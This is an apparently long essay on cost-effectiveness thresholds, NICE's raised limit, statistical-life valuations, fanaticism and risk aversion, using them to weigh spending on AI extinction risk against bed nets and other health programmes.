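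It is hard to estimate how much health extra spending produces, because sicker places often get more money, which can make spending look harmful. Karl Claxton and colleagues studied how death rates in England respond to health spending after allowing for differences in need. According to iDSI (2015), their best estimate was that the National Health Service produces one more QALY for every extra £12,936 it spends, about half of British GDP per person.

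*Country-Level Cost-Effectiveness Thresholds* (Woods, Revill and Sculpher, 2016) extrapolated from the British figure to other countries, using evidence on how much more people will pay for safety as they get richer. The last column below applies the old WHO multiples to the national incomes implied by the paper's results.

| Country | Threshold from opportunity cost | As a share of GDP per person | One to three times GDP per person |
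|---|---|---|---|
| Malawi | $3 to $116 | 1% to 51% | $230 to $680 |
| Cambodia | $44 to $518 | 4% to 51% | $1,000 to $3,000 |
| El Salvador | $422 to $1,967 | 11% to 51% | $3,900 to $11,600 |
| Kazakhstan | $4,485 to $8,018 | 32% to 59% | $14,000 to $41,000 |

The ranges are very wide for the poorest countries, and they all start from one rich country's data, but they all stay below GDP per person. In Malawi, the old upper limit was about six times the highest figure that Woods and colleagues thought plausible.

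Most governments haven't adopted these estimates. *Cost effectiveness thresholds in policy and practice* compares official thresholds with estimates of opportunity cost. Only eight countries had both, and the two matched in only three.

### England raises its limit

England shows how much a threshold can depend on politics. Until April 2026, NICE's usual limit for recommending a medicine was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. On 1 December 2025 the British government announced a trade deal in which the United States removed tariffs on British medicines for three years in exchange for Britain spending more on new drugs. Ministers told NICE to raise its range to £25,000 to £35,000, and NICE says the change is meant to support the life sciences industry and the wider economy. It expects to recommend three to five more medicines a year. For very rare diseases it already accepts £100,000 to £300,000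 per QALY, according to its FAQ on the change.

Raising the limit does not make NHS money more productive. If £12,936 still buys a QALY in existing services, patients elsewhere lose about 2.7 QALYs for each QALY gained from a drug at the new upper limit. The Nuffield Trust's *We need transparency about diverted NHS funds under US trade agreement* describes a smaller gap. It says that new branded medicines produce about half as much health as the same money would in services such as GP care.

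*Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals* (Cross, Claxton and Hill) estimates that the whole deal will cost the English NHS £44.7 billion by the end of 2036, which would lead to about 229,000 extra deaths. The estimate assumes that the government provides no extra money to cover the cost (BMJ Group, 2026). It also includes a cut in the rebates that drug companies pay, so the higher threshold is responsible for only part of the total.

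*Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?* criticises the estimate for carrying over all the uncertainty in a contested figure for how much health NHS spending produces. But that figure would have to be very wrong to justify the new range. Even if a QALY in existing services costs £20,000, funding a drug at £35,000 per QALY still loses more health than it gains.

The drug industry's trade body has estimated that 15,000 patients a year could benefit, as Marshall (2026) reported in November in *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*. The two estimates are compatible because one covers only the people who get the new drugs. The chairs of six parliamentary committees have asked the National Audit Office to examine whether the deal is value for money (Bone, 2026, *Parliamentary committees ask National Audit Office to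 look at UK–US pharmaceuticals deal*).

Judging AI work against NICE's limit alone would therefore be a mistake. At about $1.30 to the pound, the limit is roughly $33,000 to $46,000 per QALY, while existing NHS services produce a QALY for about $17,000. An NHS-funded AI programme costing $25,000 per life-year would fall within the limit but still take more health from NHS patients than it gave to others.

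### Small changes to a fixed budget

An opportunity-cost threshold is the marginal cost of improving health, so it applies only to programmes that are small compared with the budget. Suppose a ministry spends $10 million on each of four programmes, which avert a DALY for $50, $100, $150 and $200. The money for a new $10 million programme should come from the least cost-effective of the four, so the threshold is $200 per DALY averted.

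If the new programme instead needs all $40 million and averts a DALY for $150, it passes the $200 threshold and averts about 267,000 DALYs. But the four programmes it replaces were averting about 417,000. The right threshold for a change this large is $96 per DALY, the average cost across the whole budget.

Proposed spending on AI risk can be very large. One per cent of American GDP is about $300 billion a year, or 25 times what the governments of all low-income countries spend on health. A threshold estimated from small changes in spending can't be used to estimate how much health the world would lose if that sum came out of health budgets.

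A further difficulty is that the money for AI safety probably wouldn't come out of health budgets. It comes from AI companies, charitable foundations and government departments that deal with science or security. If a foundation would otherwise have bought bed nets, someone loses about one healthy year of life for each $50 it spends on AI safety. If an AI company would otherwise have bought more computer chips, the health given up may be close to zero. If a government raises taxes to pay for the work, people mostly give up some of their own consumption. So a programme's opportunity cost depends on who pays for it, even when its effect on extinction risk is the same.

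### The value of a statistical life

The costs of crash barriers and clean-air rules fall on taxpayers, drivers and firms rather than on a health budget. To decide whether such measures are worth it, many governments use the value of a statistical life, which is what people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, scaled up to one death prevented. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their own risk by one in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Researchers estimate these amounts by asking people or by looking at how much extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs.

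American agencies value a statistical life at around $10 million or more. Jones applies this to AI, calculating that removing a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to each American. This is more than a year's GDP per person, which is about $85,000. Spread over the two decades in which the danger might arrive, it comes to $5,000 a year, or a little over 5% of GDP per person.

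Jones compares this with COVID-19. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%, and many AI experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. Jones admits that this doesn't show 4% was the right amount to give up.

The 5% is an upper limit because it is what people would pay to remove the whole risk. If the money removed only a tenth of the risk, they should pay only a tenth as much. Jones's model accounts for this by having Americans consume less for some years in exchange for a better chance of living out the rest of their lives. Its central case assumes a 1% risk that arrives after ten years. Half of that risk is removable, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The central case also gives no weight to future generations.

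The table shows how the best level of spending in Jones's March 2025 draft changes when one input varies and the others stay at their central values.

| Change to the central case | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
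| Value of a statistical life is $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

In the 10 million simulations that vary the inputs together, the best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP and is at least 1% in 65% of runs. If the risk can be anything up to 10%, the average rises to 20.7%.

The central result is hard to reconcile with the $10 million value per life that Jones starts from. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American. In the model, this lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The discrepancy seems to arise because Jones counts ten years of spending when calculating the reduction in risk, but only one year of lost consumption when calculating the cost.

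With ten years on both sides, the central case justifies no spending. The risk would have to reach about 2.5% before any spending was worthwhile. All the percentages in the table and the averages from the simulations would also be lower.

Even with the corrected arithmetic, someone who accepts the AI specialists' 3% estimate and Jones's other central values should want the government to spend something. But the risk needed to justify spending depends heavily on how much the money achieves. It is about 0.7% if a year's GDP would eliminate 90% of the removable risk, and about 33% if it would eliminate only 5%.

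### How much risk to accept for faster growth

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner imagine a planner who wants the best for humanity and has to decide whether to build AI that can do all human work. Building it would either raise annual economic growth from 1.75% to 30% or kill everyone at once.

Call the value of the future without such AI W₀, and the value of the future in which it goes well W_A. The planner is indifferent when the probability of extinction, p, satisfies

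(1 − p) × W_A = W₀, so p = 1 − W₀ ÷ W_A

With the inputs that Growiec and Prettner prefer, including a 3% discount rate, the planner should refuse to build the AI if the risk exceeds 0.28%. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is above that limit.

The figure is so low because Growiec and Prettner set risk aversion, or how quickly extra consumption loses its value, at 1.5, in line with most studies of individual behaviour. Any value above 1 puts a ceiling on well-being, however wealthy people become, and ordinary growth from today's incomes already takes people close to it. Explosive growth then adds only 0.28% to the well-being the planner can hope for, so it isn't worth a larger risk of losing everything.

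Small changes in the assumed level of risk aversion overturn the result. With risk aversion of 1, well-being has no ceiling and the planner accepts up to a 45% chance of immediate extinction. With risk aversion of 2, the planner accepts at most about 0.001%. Studies of how people save and insure themselves can narrow the range for individuals, but Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that nobody knows whether the same value should apply to decisions that risk human extinction.

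They also calculate how much the planner would pay to make the AI safe if it were coming anyway. Here they set risk aversion at 1, because at higher values the planner would give up almost everything. Suppose there is a 1% chance that everyone dies when AI takes control, and a further 1% chance that its goals prove impossible to correct and everyone dies 50 years later. The planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to remove both risks. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the planner would give up 25%.

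In an economy that grows by 30% a year, people who give up a quarter of their consumption still consume about as much at every date as they would otherwise have consumed a year earlier. The planner is paying with wealth that doesn't exist yet, so the percentage is a poor guide to what a government should take from taxpayers now.

Growiec and Prettner present the 10% as justified even by Yann LeCun's very low estimate of the danger. This seems wrong, because the calculation begins after AI has already taken control, and the two chances add up to a risk of about 2%. LeCun puts the risk below 0.01%, largely because he thinks a takeover is very unlikely, so someone who agreed with him would pay far less.

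The planner's willingness to pay is for complete safety, but Growiec and Prettner don't estimate what complete safety would cost or whether money can buy it, so the figure also can't serve as a spending plan. If spending 10% of consumption would remove only a hundredth of the risk, the planner should keep most of that money.

### Passing one test and failing another

Jones cites similar work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that the American government should prepare vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, tighten laboratory safety, reduce the risk of nuclear war and fund AI safety research. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already use, is enough to justify these measures. They reject the argument from future generations as a basis for policy because it could demand sacrifices that voters would never accept.

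They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and put the chance of one in the next decade at about 1.85%. They expect their measures to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to lower that chance by at least 0.1 percentage points. A catastrophe of this size would kill at least five in nine people, so:

0.001 × 5/9 × 330 million Americans ≈ 180,000 American lives saved

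At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is worth about $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7% a year for a decade, it is still worth $646 billion, well above the cost. About four-fifths of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive.

Their list covers more than AI, but it shows how a programme can meet one payer's cost-effectiveness threshold and still miss another's. The programme costs about $2.2 million per American life saved, which is low by the standards of American regulators. Counting people in all countries, it saves about 5 million lives at $80,000 each. A global health funder that can save a life with bed nets for around $5,000 should turn it down.

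The $10 million standard is 2,000 times the $5,000 standard, but the two measure different things. The $10 million is the most that people would pay to save a life, while the $5,000 is what saving a life costs in one of the cheapest places to do so. The gap therefore doesn't mean that American officials care 2,000 times as much about life as charities do. A funder with a limited budget looks for the lowest price, just as a shopper who would pay $100 for a coat will still buy it for $20.

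Differences in income also explain part of the gap. Jones's $10 million is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. In a country where people consume $600 a year, the same multiple gives $108,000. Nets are worth far more than they cost by that standard too. Poor countries go without them because they lack the money, and a willingness-to-pay test would not change that.

Each test suits a particular decision. The value of a statistical life helps a government judge whether its citizens would rather have more safety or keep their money. Thousands of programmes can pass this test at once, because it doesn't rank them or assume a fixed budget. A threshold based on opportunity cost helps a health service avoid losing more health than it gains. A charitable funder needs an even stricter test, because it can choose among countries and causes, and has to compare every grant with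 the best one it could have made instead.

Whether Shulman and Thornley's programme passes the American test depends on their assumption that it reduces the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. They support this number with a thought experiment rather than evidence. They ask readers to imagine 1,000 worlds that fit what we know about ours, and say it is plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. They think 0.5 points is more realistic. The next table keeps the cost at $400 billion and varies only the risk reduction.

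| Fall in the risk of catastrophe | Cost per American life saved | Cost per life saved worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | $440,000 | $16,000 |
| 0.1 points | $2.2 million | $80,000 |
| 0.01 points | $22 million | $800,000 |
| 0.001 points | $220 million | $8 million |

The programme meets the American threshold of $10 million a life in the first two rows and fails it in the last two. In every row, it costs far more than $5,000 per life saved. To be as cost-effective as bed nets in Congo, it would have to lower the risk by about two percentage points, which is more than the entire 1.85% risk that Shulman and Thornley estimate.

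This does not mean that the American government should spend the $400 billion on nets. At $4,100 per death averted, that sum would have to avert about 98 million deaths, but only about 60 million people die worldwide each year. Opportunities to save lives that cheaply would run out long before the money did. For a charity with $276 million, nets are a real alternative to work on AI, so the stricter test is the right one. A government with hundreds of billions has to compare AI work with much more expensive ways of saving lives. Cross and colleagues estimate that additional spending on existing health services in England averts a death for about £153,000, or $200,000.

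A national test also leaves out people in other countries who benefit. In an American analysis, that excludes about 96% of the people the measures would protect. If each government counted its own citizens and they shared the bill, programmes that are too expensive for any one country could still pass. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, it is not worth the cost for the United States alone, but it could be for a group of countries. They would still have to agree on who pays, and each would be tempted to leave the bill to the others.

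## Small chances of enormous losses

Shulman and Thornley argue that a government should spend $400 billion to reduce the probability of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Many people distrust arguments that set spending by multiplying a small probability by a huge loss. Some of that distrust comes from confusing two different probabilities.

### The risk and the grant

The probability that AI causes extinction is separate from the probability that a particular grant prevents it. Forecasters put the first anywhere from under 1% to above 10%, and the second depends on the size of the grant. The table assumes that the risk is 3%, that $3 billion cuts it by 1% in relative terms (the forum post's figure), and that every dollar is equally effective. The worldwide effort that halves the risk is hypothetical and included for comparison.

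| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI causes extinction | 1 in 33 |
| A worldwide effort that halves the risk prevents it | 1 in 67 |
| A $3 billion programme prevents it | 1 in 3,300 |
| A $276 million grant prevents it | 1 in 36,000 |
| A $1 million grant prevents it | 1 in 10 million |
| A $4,100 donation prevents it | 1 in 2.4 billion |

Only the last two probabilities are below one in a million, and they are that small because a donor pays for only a very small share of the work. The worldwide effort would have a 1 in 500 chance of saving everyone, even at the superforecasters' estimate of 0.4%.

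*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that safety engineers routinely work on risks of one in a million. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Airlines still train every pilot to handle it, although each pilot's training removes only a tiny part of that risk. Astronomers look for asteroids large enough to end civilisation, though the chance of such an impact is at most about one in a million per century.

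A commenter on the post adds that a tiny probability is trustworthy if good records or a well-understood model support it. Estimates for engine failures and asteroids meet that standard. The one-in-10-million estimate for a $1 million grant doesn't, because it relies on a guess about the price of safety, and such guesses differ by a factor of 900. I think this is a better reason to doubt the estimate than how small it is.

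### Pascal's mugging

Expected value theory sets no minimum probability below which an outcome can be ignored. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an article on the website utilitarianism.net, compares a charity that is certain to save one life with another that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second ranks higher because it saves ten lives in expectation. A charity with one chance in 10^26 of saving 10^27 lives also saves ten in expectation, so a funder who maximises expected value must choose it over the certain rescue, even though it will almost certainly save no one. This implication is called fanaticism, the view that a tiny enough chance of a large enough gain is better than any certain modest gain.

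The best-known test case is Pascal's mugging, a name coined by Eliezer Yudkowsky. In Nick Bostrom's paper *Pascal's mugging*, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer and finally wins with a promise of 1,000 quadrillion happy days. If Pascal thinks there is even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that the mugger will keep this promise, handing over the wallet is worth 1,000 happy days in expectation.

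One answer, in line with Karnofsky's adjustment for rough estimates, is that Pascal should find larger promises less believable. But this works only if the probability of a payoff falls faster than its size grows, and Pascal would need a reason to think it always does.

If only people now alive count, the argument for AI work is quite unlike the mugger's, because at most 8.2 billion lives are at stake. To match the nets, the $276 million has to lower the risk by one in 120,000, and nobody can shrink that figure by promising a larger payoff. If 10^16 future life-years also count, a reduction of about one in 3 billion is enough. Larger estimates of future life-years make the required reduction smaller still, without limit, and the argument starts to resemble the mugging.

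### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that dropping expected value theory does not solve the problem. They imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and reduces the probability to 99.9% of what it was. Each swap seems worth making, but after about 13,800 of them the chance of any extra life is below one in a million, and after 50,000 it is below one in 10^21.

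The argument has two premises:

1. A large enough increase in a good outcome can always make up for a slight fall in its probability.
2. If A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Philosophers call this transitivity.

Together they imply fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. Anyone who rejects fanaticism has to give up a premise.

If we give up transitivity, each ticket can be better than the one before it even though the last is worse than the first. A person with such preferences might pay for 50,000 swaps and then pay again to get the original ticket back. Beckstead and Thomas mostly set this option aside.

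Giving up the first premise means turning down one of the devil's offers, even though the prize could be as large as you like and the chance of winning is only 0.1% lower. One could justify this by saying that value has a ceiling. Perhaps ten billion happy years are already nearly as good as anything could be, so 10^80 years would add almost nothing. But this implies that a coin toss that gives ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails is better than one that gives 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. A ceiling on the total value in the world also makes our duties depend on distant events. If enough good lives had been lived in remote galaxies long ago, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty today would hardly matter.

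Another example from the paper makes the first premise harder to reject. A raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. An improved version saves 10,000 people, except that in 1% of wins the rescue partly fails and saves 999. That is surely better, and the same kind of improvement can be repeated, each time saving ten times as many people in the usual case and one fewer in the failure. After 1,000 rounds, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving an immense number of people and otherwise saves nobody. Someone who thinks that no number of lives could make up for the drop from 10% to 9.9% must reject one of these improvements.

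Fanaticism has its own problems. Suppose a fair coin is flipped until it lands heads, and the gamble saves two people if that takes one flip, four if it takes two, eight if it takes three, and so on. The expected number saved is infinite, because each possible result adds one life to the expectation. The number actually saved is always finite, so whatever it is, a fanatic would rather trade it for another run of the same gamble. Beckstead and Thomas also show that fanatics must prefer any chance, however small, of an infinite reward to any finite good.

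### Wilkinson's case for fanaticism

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) accepts these consequences. Wilkinson's example is a donor who can use $2,000 either to prevent one death from malaria for certain or to fund research on computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a minuscule chance of one day allowing infinitely many happy lives. Wilkinson concludes that funding it is the better choice, even if its chance of success is one in 10^100.

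He thinks our intuitions to the contrary are unreliable because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as willing to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in 1,000,000. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

Wilkinson's main argument is that events we can't affect shouldn't change what we ought to do. The utilitarianism.net article has a simpler version, to which I have added numbers. A funder can save one person for certain or take a 0.1% chance of saving 1,001. Meanwhile, on a distant planet, between zero and 1,000 people will be saved whatever the funder does. Zero has a 0.1% chance, and every other number has a 0.0999% chance. By coincidence, zero comes up exactly when the funder's gamble would succeed.

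| People saved in both places | If the funder plays safe | If the funder gambles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0999% |
| Each number from 2 to 1,000 | 0.0999% | 0.0999% |
| 1,001 | 0.0999% | 0.1% |

The gamble gives better totals because it turns a small part of the chance of saving one person into a chance of saving 1,001. If the distant planet is irrelevant, the gamble must also be better when we consider the funder's choice alone. The same reasoning applies to a one-in-a-billion chance of saving slightly more than a billion people.

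Wilkinson makes a similar argument using the ancient Indus Valley. Someone who rejects fanaticism may have to prefer a gamble while unsure how well people lived there, even though they know they would stop preferring it whatever archaeologists discovered.

However, the two principles behind the distant-planet argument can't both hold for every gamble. The first is that we should ignore uncertainty about places we can't affect, and the second is that we should prefer the option with better chances of good totals. They contradict each other when applied to gambles with infinitely many outcomes, such as the repeated coin flip. One could still keep both for gambles with finitely many outcomes, but the contradiction makes them less secure than they first appear. I think Wilkinson shows that rejecting fanaticism has unwelcome consequences, but not that we should accept fanaticism.

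### Ignoring very small chances

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, the philosopher Bradley Monton argues instead for rounding very small probabilities down to zero, whatever is at stake. Nick Smith, another philosopher, gives a practical reason for allowing this. Nobody can calculate with perfect precision, so a rule that lets us ignore outcomes with zero probability has to allow a margin of error. We may then also ignore outcomes whose probability is within that margin of zero.

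Wilkinson replies that the new rule also needs a margin of error. If we may ignore anything below one in a million, we should be allowed to ignore two in a million, then three, and eventually everything. Smith seems to prefer a threshold that varies with the decision, which avoids some paradoxes but doesn't rule out fanaticism.

The effect of a fixed threshold also depends on how finely we describe outcomes. A 50% chance of ten more years of life can be divided into countless slightly different lives, each with a tiny probability, and a strict rule would ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas therefore consider ignoring only the most extreme outcomes at either end of the range. But then saving 10^80 people with a probability just below the threshold is no better than saving one person with a probability just above it. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the rule leads either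 to verdicts much like those of fanaticism or to circular preferences.

This rule is a problem for funders because its result depends on how they divide their money. In the table of grants, the $276 million has a 1 in 36,000 chance of preventing extinction, well above a threshold of one in a million. If the funder splits it into 276 grants of $1 million, each grant's chance falls below the threshold, and under the rule the funder should reject them all. The same reasoning would let an airline reject training for each pilot individually.

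Kosonen (2023) argues in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* that ignoring small probabilities doesn't defeat the case for protecting future generations. According to a forum *Summary* of the paper, we should plausibly ask whether everyone working on the problem together has a real chance of success. Kosonen conservatively estimates that $1 billion of AI safety work would lower the risk of extinction by at least one in 100,000.

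A donor might count only their own contribution because other people's grants will go ahead anyway, but the same reasoning would excuse each pilot from training. Considering the whole effort answers the complaint that one grant's effect is too small to count, but it doesn't make the grant more cost-effective. At Kosonen's figure, $1 billion saves an expected 82,000 people at about $12,000 each, so bed nets would still save more lives for the money.

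### The dismal theorem

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman published what he called the dismal theorem, which shows how very unlikely climate disasters can overwhelm a cost-benefit analysis. He assumed that the probability of terrible outcomes falls only slowly as they get worse, and that the value of extra income rises without limit as people approach having nothing.

The table gives a hypothetical example with a risk aversion of 2, which means a dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone after their income falls by 90%.

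| Income left after the disaster | Probability | Value of an extra dollar | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 1 in 100 | 100 | 1 |
| A hundredth | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| A thousandth | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |

The expected value of having one more dollar after a disaster is infinite, because each worse disaster adds more to that value than the one before. Taken literally, this means people today should give up almost everything they have to leave a little more for the future.

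The usual reply is that society can spend only a limited amount, and that spending it changes the calculation. Suppose we stored enough food and equipment to guarantee everyone at least a hundredth of today's income. Nobody could then fall to a thousandth, and the total in the last column would be about 12 instead of infinity. After that, further stores have a finite value that we can compare with their cost.

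Extinction doesn't fit the theorem well, because there would be no survivors for whom an extra dollar could be precious. The loss would be the lives themselves, and people put finite prices on small risks to their own lives. Sharing such a risk with everyone else doesn't make avoiding it worth their whole income. Weitzman's result is still a useful warning that an average can depend almost entirely on the least understood part of the range.

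### Testing attitudes to risk

Some people reject expected value for a less exotic reason, which is that they dislike risk. In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities tested how much this matters when choosing between causes. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* compares charities that help people and animals with hypothetical projects against existential risk in general, not AI alone. It distinguishes three attitudes:

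- Aversion to the worst outcomes. The model ranks possible states of the world from worst to best and gives extra weight to the worst.
- Aversion to making no difference. Two models give extra weight to cases in which the donation achieves nothing or does harm. One goes by how an outcome ranks, the other by how bad it is.
- Aversion to ambiguity, or unknown odds. The model credits a project for lowering the probability of catastrophe, whether or not one was coming, but gives extra weight to the most pessimistic estimates of its effect.

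The next table gives some of the results. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of benefit per $1,000, and a score of 1 means at least 10. A negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing. The units differ between attitudes, so only scores in the same column are comparable. The effects of near-term projects last 100 to 1,000 years, and those of long-term projects last 10,000 to 100,000 years. The "risky" projects could achieve more but are less likely to work and more likely to backfire.

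| Project | No risk aversion | Averse to worst outcomes | Averse to no difference (by rank) | Averse to ambiguity (stronger version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term, risky | 5 | 4 | −5 | −5 |
| Long-term, cautious | 4 | 3 | −3 | 4 |
| Near-term, risky | 3 | 2 | −3 | −3 |
| Near-term, cautious | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Bed nets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Aversion to the worst outcomes should favour work against extinction. Someone with this attitude might prefer a 1% chance of saving 900 people to a 99% chance of saving ten, even though the first option saves slightly fewer people in expectation, because 900 deaths are so much worse than ten. In the table, all four projects still do at least about as well as nets, but their lead looks no larger than it was without risk aversion. This may be because the model's bad states also include immense suffering among farmed hens and shrimp, so extinction gets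 only part of the extra weight.

Aversion to making no difference has a much stronger effect, and it favours nets. Without risk aversion, a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people is as good as saving ten for certain. Rethink Priorities calculates that a donor who would need a 3% chance to consider the two equally good shouldn't fund any of the four projects. The effect of this seemingly mild preference grows as probabilities shrink. With weights that follow a simple power curve, the donor treats a chance of one in 10 million as about one in 1.6 billion.

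Aversion to achieving nothing also affects choices within global health. A campaign for road safety laws with a 24% chance of success has about the same expected value as bed nets, but a low to moderate level of this aversion cuts the campaign's value relative to nets by at least half.

The cautious projects still beat nets under aversion to ambiguity, but the risky ones rate worse than doing nothing under the stronger version of this attitude. This gives an AI funder a reason to prefer work that is unlikely to backfire. However, many of the study's inputs are guesses, including how likely the projects are to work, so the signs and rankings of the results are more informative than their sizes.

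### Many small bets and one large one

Health agencies normally add up expected QALYs and ignore risk. This is sensible when they pay for many programmes whose results are independent. NICE recommends around 70 medicines a year. Suppose each is expected to produce 1,000 QALYs, give or take another 1,000. The yearly total is then 70,000, give or take about 8,400, or 12%. Over ten years the margin shrinks to 4%. An agency that turned down medicines with higher expected gains because they were uncertain would lose QALYs every year and gain hardly any certainty.

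Long shots also become less risky when an agency takes many independent ones. Suppose it can choose between a 99% chance of saving ten people and a 1% chance of saving 1,200. If it chooses only once, the long shot will almost certainly save nobody. If it makes 10,000 independent choices, always taking the long shot has about a 96% chance of saving more people in total than always taking the safer option. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most risk-averse people would therefore want to maximise expected value consistently over a long series of decisions.

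Monton objects that we live only once and make too few decisions to expect extreme long shots to succeed. Wilkinson replies that the world's future depends on the decisions of a great many people, whose gambles can average out even if one person's can't.

Neither Zhao's argument nor Wilkinson's reply helps much with extinction, because the success of every grant to prevent an AI catastrophe depends on the same event. If no catastrophe was coming, 70 such grants would save nobody. If each grant had a one in 120,000 chance of success, a funder would need about 83,000 independent grants for an even chance of at least one success. At $276 million each, they would cost $23 trillion, and they could be independent only if there were thousands of separate possible extinctions to prevent.

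So an agency that ignores risk when it assesses medicines needs another reason for ignoring it here. It could argue that each person's own risk of death is what matters. Or it could decide to be cautious, but it would then have to choose whether to guard mainly against a shared catastrophe or against wasting its budget. Households pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back because losing a home would be so bad. An agency that applied the same reasoning to its population would pay more than the expected value to prevent a shared catastrophe. An agency that mainly feared wasting its budget would pay less than the expected value and buy bed nets instead.

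I find the first kind of caution easier to defend in a public agency, which exists to protect people rather than its own record of success. But it justifies paying more for AI safety only if the spending would help in the worst cases, and nobody has shown that it would.

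## Fairness to people who are ill now

The calculations so far treat a healthy year as worth the same whoever gets it, but most people who set health priorities would also consider who benefits. Pratt and colleagues, for instance, take health justice to mean bringing everyone in the world up to at least a decent level of health, with some priority for the worst off. They cite a 1990 commission's estimate that only 5% of the world's resources for health research went to the problems of poorer countries, where 93% of preventable deaths occurred. A funder that maximises healthy years can neglect the same people for decades if they are expensive to reach.

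### Who counts as worst off

Solberg and Gamlund compare several fairness rules using an invented case. Groups of 1,000 people of different ages are about to die, and a health service has to choose which group to save, knowing that anyone it saves will live to 86. Most people would save 30-year-olds over 70-year-olds. The 30-year-olds would gain 56 years each instead of 16, they have had less of a normal lifespan (the "fair innings" argument), and more of them have children to support. The rules conflict when the choice is between infants and 15-year-olds. The infants would gain more years and have lived fewer, but some ethicists give extra priority to people aged 15 to 40, and society has already invested in the teenagers. Solberg and Gamlund don't try to settle how much each rule should count.

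Bed nets do well on fair innings because they mostly save children under five. Extinction would also kill the roughly 650 million children under five, but they are only about 8% of humanity. Most of the people that work on AI risk might save have already lived for decades.

Some health services give priority to severe illness instead. NICE multiplies QALYs by 1.2 or 1.7 for patients whose illness takes away much of the healthy life they could otherwise expect. The higher weight applies to those who would lose at least 95% of it, or at least 18 QALYs. A child who dies of malaria would qualify for the higher weight, and so would nearly everyone killed in an extinction, so the weights don't favour either group.

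An agency that judges severity by people's prospects today would give no extra weight to people at risk from AI or to children without bed nets. The AI specialists put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 3%, and by GiveWell's figures for Uganda, malaria kills about 3% of children without nets before they turn five. A severity weight would therefore favour treating a child already in hospital with malaria over preventing either risk.

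Financial protection means keeping medical bills from ruining families. A bed net that prevents malaria also saves parents the cost of treatment and the wages they would lose while caring for a sick child. Preventing extinction has no such benefit, because extinction would leave no survivors to face medical bills, though preventing a lesser AI catastrophe might have one.

### Weighting the healthy years

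Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis shows which groups gain health from a programme and which lose it, including people who go without because the money went elsewhere. Analysts can then weight each group's healthy years, for example with

weight = (65 ÷ H)^ε

Here H is the number of healthy years people in the group can expect over a lifetime, 65 is the same number for a better-off group, and ε measures how much the analyst dislikes inequality. If ε is zero, everyone's years count equally.

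Suppose the poorest fifth of the world can expect 50 healthy years and everyone else 65. Nets help only the poorest fifth, while AI work protects everybody. The next table uses the earlier costs per life-year of $50 for nets and $24 for AI work. The $24 figure assumes the specialists' 3% risk and the forum post's price of $3 billion for a 1% relative cut in that risk.

| ε | Weight for the poorest fifth | Weighted life-years per $1 million, nets | Weighted life-years per $1 million, AI work |
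|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 20,000 | 42,000 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 34,000 | 47,000 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 57,000 | 57,000 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 97,000 | 74,000 |

Bed nets match AI work when a healthy year for the poorest fifth counts nearly three times as much as one for anyone else. With the superforecasters' estimate of 0.4%, nets rank higher even without this weighting. Analysts usually choose the inequality-aversion parameter, ε, by asking people how much total health they would give up to narrow a health gap, and the answers vary widely.

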